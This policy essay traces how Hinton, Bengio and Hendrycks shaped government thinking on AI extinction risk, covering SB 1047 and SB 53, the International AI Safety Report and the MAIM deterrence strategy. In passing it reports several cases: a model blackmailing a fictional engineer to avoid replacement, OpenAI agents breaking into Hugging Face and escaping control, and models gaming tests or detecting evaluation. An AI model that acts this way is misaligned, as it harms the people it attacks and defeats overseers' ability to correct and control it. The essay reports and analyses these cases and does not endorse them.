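Yann LeCun was a postdoctoral researcher under Hinton in Toronto, and the two shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Bengio. LeCun has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity below 0.01%, less than the chance that an asteroid does. Hinton's public estimates are at least a thousand times higher. Because the two disagree so widely, an official can't settle the question by deferring to the most eminent expert.

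The interviewer at AI for Good had spoken to LeCun the day before and described his views to Hinton. LeCun thought that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, could not become very powerful because they learn mostly from text, cannot plan and have no "world model", an internal picture of how the world works. He also thought AI was unlikely to develop bad intentions, like a desire for self-preservation, unless somebody designed them in.

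Hinton replied that AI was improving at all of these things. The interviewer then raised an Apple paper in which reasoning models gave up on very hard puzzles. Hinton said that people also give up on such puzzles, and we don't conclude that people can't reason. His reply answers the claim that the models can't reason at all, but it doesn't show that they will get good enough to be dangerous. LeCun's argument is also limited, because he is trying to build systems that have world models and can plan. If he is right about language models, the danger Hinton describes might come later and from a different kind of machine.

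On intentions, Hinton cited a model that had decided to blackmail an engineer who was going to turn it off, although nobody had trained it to. He didn't mention that the engineer was fictional. Testers at Anthropic had planted emails about an affair in a made-up company and given the model few options other than blackmail or accepting its replacement. The test is evidence that harmful behaviour can appear without anyone designing it, which LeCun doubted, but we can infer little from it about how often this would happen in ordinary use. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face a year later are stronger evidence for Hinton's view, because the company they attacked was real.

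Hinton and LeCun agree more about remedies than about risk. LeCun responded to Hinton's maternal proposal by writing that it was a simplified version of his own idea. He wants to build systems that can pursue only the objectives people give them, within fixed guardrails that include submission to humans and empathy. The two disagree mainly about how hard this would be. LeCun treats it as an engineering job, while Hinton thinks a smarter system would find ways around the guardrails.

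### The radiologists

Hinton's critics often cite a forecast he made at a 2016 conference in Toronto. The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025) quotes him as saying that "people should stop training radiologists now" because it was "just completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years. He added that it might take ten, a hedge that people usually leave out but that the forum post *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?* includes. He also compared radiologists to a cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff and hasn't yet looked down.

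Almost ten years after Hinton's prediction, *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10%, that they are in short supply, and that their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025. *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* (Radiology Business) adds that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had increased its radiology staff by 55% since 2016.

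Besides reading scans, radiologists consult other doctors and monitor patients, and some perform procedures, so when software speeds up the reading they spend more time on their other work. The American public health programmes Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Demand for scans has also increased, partly because the population is ageing and partly because AI has made scans cheaper and faster to produce. Radiologists' caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025.

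Hinton was much closer to right about the technology. El Espectador's *La IA no sustituirá a los radiólogos, pero cambiará drásticamente su trabajo* (2026) reports that some systems now interpret certain images as well as trained radiologists, and sometimes better. American regulators have authorised about 1,400 medical AI devices, and about three quarters of them are for radiology.

In 2025 he said that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only image analysis. According to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, he maintained that he was wrong on timing but not direction. At AI for Good he said he had been wrong "by about a factor of three", partly because he underestimated how conservative the medical profession is. This is a fair account of the technical forecast, but it doesn't justify the advice to stop training radiologists.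 If he had expected them to keep the rest of their work, there was no reason to stop training them. Training takes five or six years, so a halt in 2016 would have begun to reduce the supply of new radiologists in about 2021, when case loads were rising. The Decoder argues that the consequences for patients could have been severe.

The economist Joshua Gans was in the audience and found the argument compelling. When he and his co-authors later examined what radiologists do, they found five roles that would remain for humans, at least in the short and medium term.

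This should certainly reduce our trust in Hinton's predictions when he sounds certain. Suppose we thought it equally likely that things he calls obvious come true 95% of the time or only 60% of the time. After one miss, the chance that the 95% figure is right falls from 50% to about 11%. His warning about extinction is a much more cautious kind of claim, because he puts the chance at 10% to 20% and describes that number as a gut feeling rather than calling extinction obvious.

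How Hinton went wrong about radiologists is more useful to know than the fact that he did. He reasoned directly from what a machine would be able to do to what would happen, and missed the payment rules, the demand for scans and radiologists' other tasks. His extinction argument makes a similar jump, from machines that are smarter than people to machines that take over. But radiologists were protected mostly because hospitals and regulators had to agree before software could replace anyone, and an AI system that had escaped control could act without their agreement. Hinton has also made a forecast that he now considers too slow, that AGI was 30 to 50 years away.

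Hinton's failed prediction is politically damaging, whatever it proves. In September 2026, a week before news outlets reported on his briefing of members of Congress, *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (Bolt, 2026) used it as a reason to doubt fears about AI in general.

### What governments heard from him

Hinton has advantages that few others who warn about AI have. He helped invent the technology, so it is hard to say he doesn't understand it, and he left a senior job at Google before he began to criticise the industry. He also speaks plainly. He compares today's AI to a cute tiger cub that will grow up, and says that anyone who wants to know what life is like when you aren't the most intelligent species should ask a chicken. These comparisons are easy to remember, but they only hold if AI will become dangerous, which LeCun disputes. People know that tiger cubs become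 dangerous because they have seen adult tigers, but nobody has seen what today's AI will become.

Hinton shared the Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield in October 2024, which gave him a larger audience. The committee honoured his work on neural networks and did not assess his views on extinction, but journalists have introduced him as a Nobel laureate ever since. In his speech at the Stockholm banquet, he warned that nobody knows whether humans can stay in control of beings more intelligent than themselves.

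Given his fame, Hinton had surprisingly few recorded contacts with officials before September 2026, and some were not about extinction. In May 2024 he told the BBC that people in Downing Street had consulted him and that he had advised them to consider a universal basic income, a regular payment to every citizen, because of AI's effect on jobs. That August he co-signed a letter supporting California's AI bill SB 1047, which the governor vetoed. In November 2025 he discussed AI publicly with US senator Bernie Sanders.

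On the five steps of influence, these contacts are good evidence of exposure but weak evidence of belief, because Sanders was already a critic of the technology companies and SB 1047 already had a sponsor. Sunak and von der Leyen took public positions when they quoted the Statement on AI Risk, but Hinton was one of hundreds of signatories. No formal act or law before September 2026 can be traced to him in particular. He may well have had more effect through the press, by making the subject respectable enough for other people to raise with their representatives, though such influence rarely leaves a record. NDTV Profit (2026) reported that he told members of Congress in September 2026 that they had "[m]aybe a year" to act, which would require much faster action than his earlier warnings had demonstrably produced.

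## Yoshua Bengio's testimony and the International AI Safety Report

Yoshua Bengio has addressed officials directly, whereas Hinton has mostly reached them through the press. Bengio first recommended AI policies to US senators as a witness, and later chaired the International AI Safety Report, a scientific report for governments that makes no policy recommendations.

Bengio testified before the Senate's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law on 25 July 2023, eight weeks after the Statement on AI Risk. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2023), Senator Richard Blumenthal presided and Stuart Russell of Berkeley also testified. Dario Amodei of Anthropic was another witness.

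### What Bengio told the senators

Bengio (2023) wrote in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* that he used to think human-level AI, or AGI, was a few decades to a century away. He now expected it within a few years to a couple of decades, and said Hinton and LeCun agreed. The early end of the range worried him most, because he thought regulators and international organisations would need more than five years to prepare.

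Bengio thought that AI systems still lacked something needed for reasoning, but that researchers could be close to a breakthrough. OpenAI released its first "reasoning" model fourteen months later, so his guess has held up fairly well, although people still argue about how well such models reason. The overall forecast is harder to check, because nobody could prove it wrong before the 2040s. He also told the senators there was a "significant probability" that superhuman AI was a few years away, but he didn't give a number.

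Bengio described three ways in which AI could do major harm. Someone could use it as a weapon, it could fail in ways nobody intended, or people could lose control of it, for example if it resisted attempts to switch it off, as Hinton also feared. To explain why developers can't just write a goal that rules this out, he compared the goal to a contract. Nobody can list every circumstance in advance, so a company can follow the letter of a contract while defeating its purpose. This was a good comparison for legislators, who have seen companies treat laws the same way. Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2026 that models had become more likely to exploit loopholes in the tests people set them, which supports the comparison.

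Bengio wrote that AI could "significantly disempower humanity", but he did not use the word "extinction" or give a probability for it. His argument was mainly about the burden of proof. He asked the senators to imagine a superhuman AI with internet access and a bank account, and said it is hard to have strong guarantees that it could not copy itself, make money, hire people and design a biological weapon. He also quoted the journalist Kelsey Piper, who wrote that if experts disagreed this much about whether a plane would land safely, nobody would let it take off.

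Senators who accept that developers must prove their systems safe can vote for testing without knowing how likely a disaster is, but those who think the government must first show a danger will want a probability, which the testimony doesn't contain. The comparison with planes is also limited, because aviation regulators can judge a new aircraft against millions of flights by older ones.

Bengio probably helped the senators most by dividing the problem into parts. He argued that AI can cause major harm only if four conditions all hold, so a government can prevent the harm by removing any one of them.

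| Condition | What Bengio meant | One measure he proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Who can use or modify powerful systems | Licences for the companies and people who do so |
| Misalignment | Whether a system acts as people intend | A ban on powerful systems that are not convincingly safe |
| Intellectual power | The algorithms, computing power and data behind a system | Registration of systems trained with more than a set amount of computing power |
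| Scope of actions | What a system can do in the world | Limits on its access to the internet and specialised tools |

Bengio also asked for a worldwide treaty, a United Nations agency like the one for nuclear energy, research spending on the scale of the space programme, and secure laboratories to develop defences against rogue AI.

Bengio proposed strict rules or bans on highly advanced AI built with methods known to produce unintended goals, such as reinforcement learning, until there was clear evidence that it was safe. In reinforcement learning, a system tries different actions and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. The proposal would have greatly changed the industry, because developers have since made this method central to training reasoning models and agents.

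In September 2023, only six weeks after the hearing, Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's leading Republican, published an outline for a law that included licences for advanced AI. This was a public position, the third of the five steps of influence. But Sam Altman of OpenAI had suggested licences to the same subcommittee in May, so we can't credit Bengio with the idea. Congress didn't pass the law.

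### A report that governments commission but do not approve

Three months after the hearing, the governments at Bletchley Park agreed to support a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI, with Bengio as chair. The British government commissioned it, and the International AI Safety Report has its secretariat in Britain's AI Security Institute. There have been three editions and two updates:

- The interim report came out in May 2024, before a summit in Seoul.
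- The first full edition followed in January 2025, before a summit in Paris. Ali (2025), in *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*, counted contributions from 100 experts across 33 countries and intergovernmental organisations.
- The writers published two shorter updates in October and November 2025. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, explained that one report a year could not keep up.
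- The second full edition appeared on 3 February 2026, before a summit in India.

For the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues had an advisory panel with one nominee each from 29 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD. The nominees gave technical feedback, but the writers had full discretion over the text. The writing group included Sayash Kapoor, and his co-author Arvind Narayanan was a senior adviser, as was Hinton. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta were among the companies that reviewed drafts.

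The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the report's supporters often cite as a model, gives governments much more power than the AI report does. Scientists write the IPCC's assessments, but government delegates approve the summary for policymakers line by line. This lets governments weaken sentences, but it also makes the summary hard for them to disown later. The AI report's writers can refuse such changes, but governments don't have to accept what the report contains.

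The International AI Safety Report mostly describes its contributors' disagreements without resolving them, because some contributors think extinction is a serious possibility and others don't. Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2026 that expert opinion on the likelihood of loss of control "varies greatly". Some experts find outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible, while others think AI will never have the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The report attributes the dispute to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them.

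This is useful because an official can ask which of those expectations new evidence supports. But "some" and "others" could mean an even split or a 95-to-5 split, and she would want to know which.

### The evidence dilemma

The International AI Safety Report says it aims to help policymakers with the "evidence dilemma", the choice between acting too early and waiting too long. The dilemma arises because AI systems improve within months, while evidence about their effects takes much longer to collect.

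According to the International AI Safety Report, the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete had been doubling about every seven months. At that rate, if researchers take two years to study how a model affects its users, new models can do tasks about eleven times as long (2^(24/7)) by the time the study is published. The results may still be correct, but hardly anyone uses the model they describe.

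More research alone doesn't solve this. Bengio and colleagues note that companies have reasons to keep important information private, and that models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. A model may therefore behave well in a test only because it detected the test.

The dilemma is less severe for some policies than for others. A duty to report serious incidents costs little if the danger turns out to be small, and it produces evidence that governments lack. A ban on reinforcement learning would be very expensive if the danger were small, so a government would want much stronger evidence before imposing one. The International AI Safety Report makes no recommendations, so it doesn't rank policies this way and leaves the hardest part of the dilemma to officials.

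In July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* presented a similar "evidence challenge" to United Nations member states. Its summary warns that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act, but it leaves out the danger of acting too early. A delegate who read only that summary would have learned a reason to act quickly but not the original dilemma's reason to act carefully.

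### "Plausible" and "unlikely"

Bengio and colleagues wrote that between now and 2030, AI progress could plausibly "slow or plateau", "continue at current rates" or "accelerate dramatically". They included four OECD scenarios, each with a historical comparison. Stalled progress would resemble that of passenger aircraft, which stopped getting faster around 1960, while accelerating progress would resemble that of DNA sequencing, which improved faster and faster for twenty years. They added that experts have little consensus on which path is most likely.

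An official can infer from this that she should prepare for very different futures, but not how much to spend on each. Climate scientists have a more precise way of writing. Since 2010 the IPCC has given its authors a common scale, in which each word stands for a range of probabilities. The main terms are these:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
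| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The International AI Safety Report rates confidence separately from likelihood, on a scale from very low to very high, based on how good the evidence is and how much experts agree. For example, we can say with very high confidence that a fair die is unlikely to land on six. If a stranger hands us a die that may be loaded, our best guess is still one in six, but we should hold it with low confidence and be ready to change it after a few throws.

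Bengio and colleagues also cite a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the probability of a version of the claim about acceleration. Researchers asked them how likely it was that, within the next few years, AI developers would make as much progress in two years as they had made in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median answer was 20% among experts on AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters, people with a strong record of forecasting in general.

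- In the words of the AI report, it is plausible that progress could "accelerate dramatically".
- In the IPCC's style, it is unlikely that developers will soon make six years' worth of progress in two years (low confidence).

Both sentences fit the same evidence, but an official might prepare after reading the first and ignore the second, even though a 20% chance of such a large change is well worth preparing for. Readers also often misinterpret probability words, so the scale works best when the numbers are printed next to the words.

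The IPCC might not have written the second sentence. It normally attaches a likelihood only to findings in which it has high confidence, and it has temperature records and many climate models to work from. Nobody has a record of past losses of control over superhuman machines. But the AI report could still adopt the IPCC's confidence ratings. Officials now have to work out from the text that the evidence for AI-assisted cyberattacks is much better than the evidence about extinction, and the ratings would show them this directly.

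### Who has used it

The United States nominated an expert for the 2025 edition but not for 2026. Bengio confirmed that American officials had commented on drafts and then declined to support the final version. The Department of Commerce, which the 2025 edition had named, gave no public explanation. The administration was leaving other international bodies at the time, so it may not have objected to anything in the text. The other 29 countries, including China, nominated experts. The International AI Safety Report states that it does not necessarily represent the views of any government, so some news reports slightly overstated these nominations by calling them backing.

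Britain's AI minister and India's technology minister each wrote a foreword to the International AI Safety Report. The Australian government has a web page about the report, where it names its nominee and repeats the main findings. This is good evidence that the three governments were aware of the report, but it doesn't show whether anyone in them changed their mind.

The link between the International AI Safety Report and legislation is clearest in California. After vetoing SB 1047 in 2024, the governor asked a group of experts for advice on regulating advanced AI. Their June 2025 report cited the January 2025 edition among many other sources. Legislators drew on the experts' report for SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and the governor signed it in September 2025. Scott Wiener, who sponsored SB 53, had also written SB 1047, so he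 hardly needed the science to persuade him, but the experts' report gave him a respectable basis for trying again.

In Europe, the people who produced the report mattered more than its text. Bengio chaired one of the groups that drafted the EU's code of practice, which shows developers of the most capable models how to comply with the AI Act. Daniel Privitera, the lead writer of the January 2025 edition, was one of his vice-chairs. Like Ian Hogarth in Britain, Bengio had been describing the danger before he got a job that let him act on it.

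The UN General Assembly set up its own 40-member scientific panel on AI in August 2025. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) names Bengio as co-chair with Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Days after the panel published its first report, the UN held a meeting on AI governance in Geneva, convening all 193 member states according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. The International AI Safety Report may have shown that such a panel was possible, but von der Leyen had called for an international panel in September 2023, before anyone had commissioned that report.

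### The chair and the campaigner

Bengio has signed three of the open letters. In June 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that tries to build AI that can answer questions and make predictions without pursuing goals of its own. The 2026 report lists this kind of research among several ways to reduce the risk of losing control of AI. Bengio, who chairs the report, therefore has a professional but not a commercial stake in one of the approaches it describes.

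Bengio tries to keep his role as the report's chair separate from his views as a researcher. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, an interview on the day the 2026 edition came out, he argued as a researcher, not as chair, that an international agreement on AI was in countries' rational interest. Again as a researcher, he said "I really don't know" when asked whether anyone would learn to align AI in time.

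The separation was harder to see in September 2026. On the 21st the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief on the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face. Its announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), states that the panel neither predicts severe loss of control nor treats the uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable. Two days later Bengio, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, called the dangers "real and imminent", while acknowledging that the future was uncertain and debated. He asked for licences, compulsory liability insurance and proof of safety before developers train a system. Most of this was similar to what he had told senators in 2023.

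Bengio's two scientific documents also define "loss of control" differently. In February, he and his colleagues reserved the term for cases in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The UN panel uses it whenever people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. OpenAI's agents did not meet the first definition, because the company contained them, but they arguably met the second for several days. An official who read both documents without comparing the definitions might think that an event experts considered far off in February had since happened.

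An official who distrusts campaigners has some reason to discount a report that one of them chairs, particularly as the chair has ultimate responsibility for it. But the text is some evidence against such bias. In February it included the judgement that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control, along with the views of experts who find extinction implausible. If Bengio had wanted the report to promote only his own views, his co-writers and reviewers seem to have prevented him.

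Some readers have nevertheless found the report too alarmed. Ireland's nominee objected to the interim edition because its language made humanity's outlook seem bleak whatever anyone did, and the report printed the objection. The 2026 edition may strengthen this complaint because it drops bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. It leaves the broader concerns to others, including the UN panel, but critics such as Kayser-Bril, who think talk of future catastrophe crowds out present harms, could reasonably cite the change as an example.

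People who share Hinton's fears can make the opposite complaint, that the International AI Safety Report understates the risk. Hinton, who advises on the report, thinks extinction is more likely than not before he allows for other people's opinions, but the report tells governments only that some experts find it plausible. Neither side can easily show that the report is wrong, because it gives no probability of extinction to dispute.

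## Dan Hendrycks's work on legislation and measurement

Hinton and Bengio mostly try to persuade decision-makers. Dan Hendrycks also builds organisations that help write bills, and he publishes tests meant to show how capable AI has become. He founded the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco in 2022 with Oliver Zhang. Earlier, during his doctorate at Berkeley, he led the creation of MMLU, which was for years a standard test for language models.

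American tax law limits how much charities can lobby, so the Center has a sister organisation, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which can lobby much more freely. The Action Fund is best known for co-sponsoring SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, with Economic Security California Action and the youth group Encode Justice. In California, a bill's sponsor is often an outside group that helps draft it and campaigns for it.

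State senator Scott Wiener started the process. According to Astral Codex Ten, a blog that supported the bill, he got the idea at "A.I. salons" in San Francisco, where researchers, entrepreneurs and activists discussed the technology. Brandon Gorrell reports in the technology publication Pirate Wires that Wiener contacted the Center, which then set up the Action Fund, and that Wiener later asked the Fund to co-sponsor a bill. Wiener therefore probably believed in the danger before the Fund existed, but he still needed a workable text. Gorrell claims that the Fund wrote the bill "in all but name". Nathan Calvin, the Fund's senior policy counsel, said it gave technical advice and that Wiener and his staff made the final decisions.

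### What SB 1047 would have required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to models that took more than 10^26 calculations to train, at a cost of more than $100 million. The most advanced models of the time used about a tenth of that computing power. Developers of larger models would have had to:

- protect a model against theft, write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down, all before training it
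- test whether it could cause "critical harm" before releasing it
- hold it back if the risk of such harm was unreasonable
- hire an outside auditor every year from 2026
- report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours.

The bill also protected employees who reported dangers. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, a court could fine the developer up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for a repeat violation.

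Critical harm included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also included damage on that scale caused by a model acting with little human oversight, in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. The last clause is about loss of control, but legislators could vote for it without deciding whether AI might kill everyone.

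In June 2024 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) gave legislators an analysis of the bill that reprinted the Statement on AI Risk and part of the pause letter. The committee called the bill a strong framework for oversight in the face of a loss of control "potentially resulting in human extinction", a phrase from an open letter by current and former AI company employees. This is unusually clear evidence that public warnings reached a legislature, but it doesn't show that members voted for the bill because of them. The legislature's findings in the bill mention only the threat of weapons and cyberattacks.

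### The scientists, the amendments and the votes

Hinton and Bengio made a narrower case for the bill than they usually make in public. They and their colleagues called it the "bare minimum for effective regulation" in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (August 2024). They warned of attacks on infrastructure, dangerous weapons and other catastrophes, possibly within years, but did not mention extinction. Employees of leading AI companies who supported the bill also wrote about biological weapons and cyberattacks, according to Axios (*Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill*, 2024).

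Fei-Fei Li, Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research group, opposed the bill. In a Fortune commentary, Li (2024) objected that it would make developers liable for other people's misuse of their models. She also feared that a mandatory "kill switch" would deter programmers from working with open models, which anyone can download and modify, and complained that the bill ignored bias and deepfakes.

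Li seems to have been wrong about the kill switch. The Assembly committee had explained in June that developers only needed to be able to shut down models they controlled, so a copy on a student's computer would not need a switch. Her concern about liability was stronger, because a company that publishes a model can't supervise what strangers do with it. Wiener's amendments partly addressed this. Calvin explains in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that a developer would be responsible only if its model had caused or materially enabled the harm, and that anyone who spent less than $10 million modifying an existing model would have no duties under the bill.

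Other amendments weakened enforcement. Wiener dropped a proposed new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and the threat of perjury charges. He limited most fines to cases of actual harm or imminent danger, and required developers to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe. Industry groups still opposed the bill, arguing in NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) that it should regulate misuse, not the development of models. Their objection would be good if misuse were the only danger, but loss of control can begin before a model's release, as the Hugging Face break-in showed.

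The extinction warnings also made it easy for opponents to attack the bill. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition* accused legislators of acting on "science fiction fantasies" and compared the bill to *The Terminator*. Some AI investors had made the same charge earlier in the summer. Bengio and colleagues had answered in their letter that if the risks were science fiction, companies should not mind being accountable for them. That answer isn't quite right, because a company has to pay for audits and lawyers whether or not the danger exists. The $100 million threshold was a better answer, because it meant that few companies would have to pay.

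The Senate passed an early version by 32 votes to 1 in May, before much of the opposition had organised. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, wrote to Wiener that she hadn't expected the bill to move quickly (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). In August the Assembly passed the amended bill by 49 to 15, according to Senator Scott Wiener's office (*Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*). The Senate then approved it again by 30 to 9. Although Wiener had weakened the bill, more senators opposed it than in May, probably because the companies and members of Congress were now paying attention.

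### Why the governor refused

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, dated 29 September 2024, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest models, although smaller ones might be equally dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He wanted regulation to be based on "empirical evidence and science". But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he rejected the view that there was no problem to solve.

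The size threshold can't have been a decisive objection for Newsom, because SB 53, which he signed a year after the veto, also applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. His concern about size did have some merit. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model that was close to OpenAI's best, and it reported that the final training run of the underlying model cost less than $6 million.

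Opposition to the bill may have influenced the veto more than Newsom's message suggests. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Nancy Pelosi, a California Democrat and former Speaker of the US House, called it "well-intentioned but ill informed" (Fortune, 2024). Nobody outside the governor's office can say how much each of these positions affected his decision.

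### What survived in later laws

Li was one of the experts whose report Wiener later used in writing SB 53. The new law kept many of the earlier bill's disclosure requirements but dropped the provisions that could have stopped a company from releasing a model.

| | SB 1047 as passed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Developers write, follow and publish one | The same for large developers |
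| Shutdown | Developers must be able to switch off models they control | No requirement |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | No ban |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Employees who report dangers | Protected | Protected |
| Largest fine | 10% of training computation costs, 30% for a repeat | $1 million per violation |

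A fine of $1 million is tiny for the companies concerned, so compliance with SB 53 depends mainly on publicity and on their wish to keep their word. But the law gives officials information they could previously only request.

New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way. The legislature passed a version in June 2025 that barred developers from releasing models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating amendments that replaced much of the text with rules like California's. The law takes effect in January 2027. Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, the third state law on frontier AI.

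Encode, Economic Security California Action and a newer group called the Secure AI Project sponsored SB 53, and the Action Fund did not. Calvin had moved to Encode by then. People who had worked on the failed bill therefore helped pass its successor, and counting only the Action Fund's own laws would leave out that contribution.

Narrower arguments probably persuaded legislatures to pass these laws. SB 53 defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025) quotes the passage about the evidence dilemma from Bengio's scientific report, whereas the committee's analysis of SB 1047 reprinted the extinction statement. The Senate's 37–0 vote on SB 53, which the 2025 analysis also records, is weaker evidence of consensus than it looks because senators cast it before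 Wiener added most of the duties on developers.

People worried about extinction still strongly influenced the result. They ran the Action Fund. Open Philanthropy, a foundation with the same concern, had given the Center for AI Safety about $10 million. Without them, there would probably have been no SB 1047, which was vetoed, and SB 53 would at least have come later. One trace of their concern remains in SB 53, which lists a model's escape from its developer's control among the possible causes of a catastrophe.

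### Superintelligence Strategy

Hendrycks turned to a different audience in March 2025. He published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data for AI developers. They argue that governments can deter each other from racing to superintelligence:

1. A country that alone controlled superintelligence could dominate every other country. If it lost control of the system, everyone would be in danger.
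2. Its rivals therefore have a strong reason to stop the project, whichever outcome they expect.
3. They have ways to do so, from cyberattacks that quietly spoil a training run to missile strikes on data centres.
4. A government that expects sabotage has little to gain from racing, so it holds back.

The three call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the doctrine of mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers. They think that the United States and China are already in this position, but that governments need to make it more stable. Governments could state which projects would provoke sabotage, for example, and build data centres far from cities. The strategy also includes keeping advanced chips and stolen models away from terrorists, and making more chips domestically.

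The second step explains why the paper suits national security officials. A general who agrees with LeCun about extinction can still accept its argument if he fears that China will win. The argument also does not depend on companies behaving well or countries trusting each other. The timing helped, since the new Trump administration had little interest in AI safety but a great deal in China. In November 2024, a commission advising Congress had proposed a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. Hendrycks and his co-authors replied that China would see such a project and sabotage it.

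An official might remember only the first step, that superintelligence would let its owner dominate the world, and conclude that her country should hurry to build it.

Critics have mostly attacked the comparison with nuclear weapons. A country can see a missile launch and retaliate, but under MAIM it must act before its rival succeeds. It may not know how close the rival is, since satellites cannot detect a better algorithm. Hendrycks and his co-authors answer that large data centres are hard to hide and AI companies are easy to spy on, so states can learn enough to act. This is plausible for a very large training run but less so for a sudden advance inside a company. OpenAI found out only afterwards what its own agents had done in July 2026, so a foreign intelligence service might easily misjudge a project it had only partly penetrated.

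A mistaken attack on a data centre could also start a war. Defenders of the strategy reply that states would begin with covert cyberattacks, and that agreed rules about escalation would make misunderstandings less likely. They may be right about small acts of sabotage, but these only delay a project, because a determined government can repair the damage and improve its defences. Deterrence would then need repeated attacks or a credible threat of serious ones, which brings back the danger of war. Delay is still useful if governments spend the time negotiating limits they can check.

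Wang left Scale AI three months after publication to lead Meta's effort to build superintelligence. His move makes the paper harder to present as a plea for restraint, though it doesn't refute the argument. Hendrycks has kept working with the same audience. His organisation, the Center for AI Safety, has founded a Frontier Security Institute, and in the announcement he called frontier AI "a national security technology".

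### Three ways to measure progress

Officials who hear that AI is advancing quickly need some way to check that claim. Hendrycks has helped create three measures of AI progress since the start of 2025, two of them with Scale AI.

| Measure | What it contains | Earlier score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, January 2025 | 2,500 very hard academic questions | About 9% at launch | About 44% (Gemini 3.1 Pro without tools, February 2026) |
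| AGI score, October 2025 | Ten mental abilities, each worth 10% | 27% (GPT-4, released March 2023) | 57% (GPT-5, released August 2025) |
| Remote Labor Index, October 2025 | 240 paid freelance projects | 2.5% at launch | Just under 4% (Claude Opus 4.5, early 2026) |

Scores on Humanity's Last Exam suggest the fastest progress. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed questions from fields such as mathematics, classics and biology, and the organisers kept only questions that leading models had failed. This guaranteed low initial scores, so some of the early rise may only reflect new models failing on different questions. The organisers thought models could plausibly pass 50% by the end of 2025, which was slightly too optimistic for models working without search or other tools. A perfect score is probably impossible, since outside reviewers have disputed many official answers in chemistry and biology.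 The organisers say that a high score would not by itself show that a system was AGI.

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and more than two dozen co-authors, including Bengio and Schmidt, define AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They test for ten abilities taken from a psychological theory of human intelligence. GPT-5 did well on reading, writing and mathematics but scored zero for storing new long-term memories.

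The 30-point rise from GPT-4 to GPT-5 took 29 months. At that rate a system would reach 100% in early 2029. Officials could easily mistake this extrapolation for a good forecast, but half of the remaining points may be much harder to gain than the others, or one new method for memory might add several at once. Equal weights can also mislead, because a system could score 90% and still remember nothing from one day to the next.

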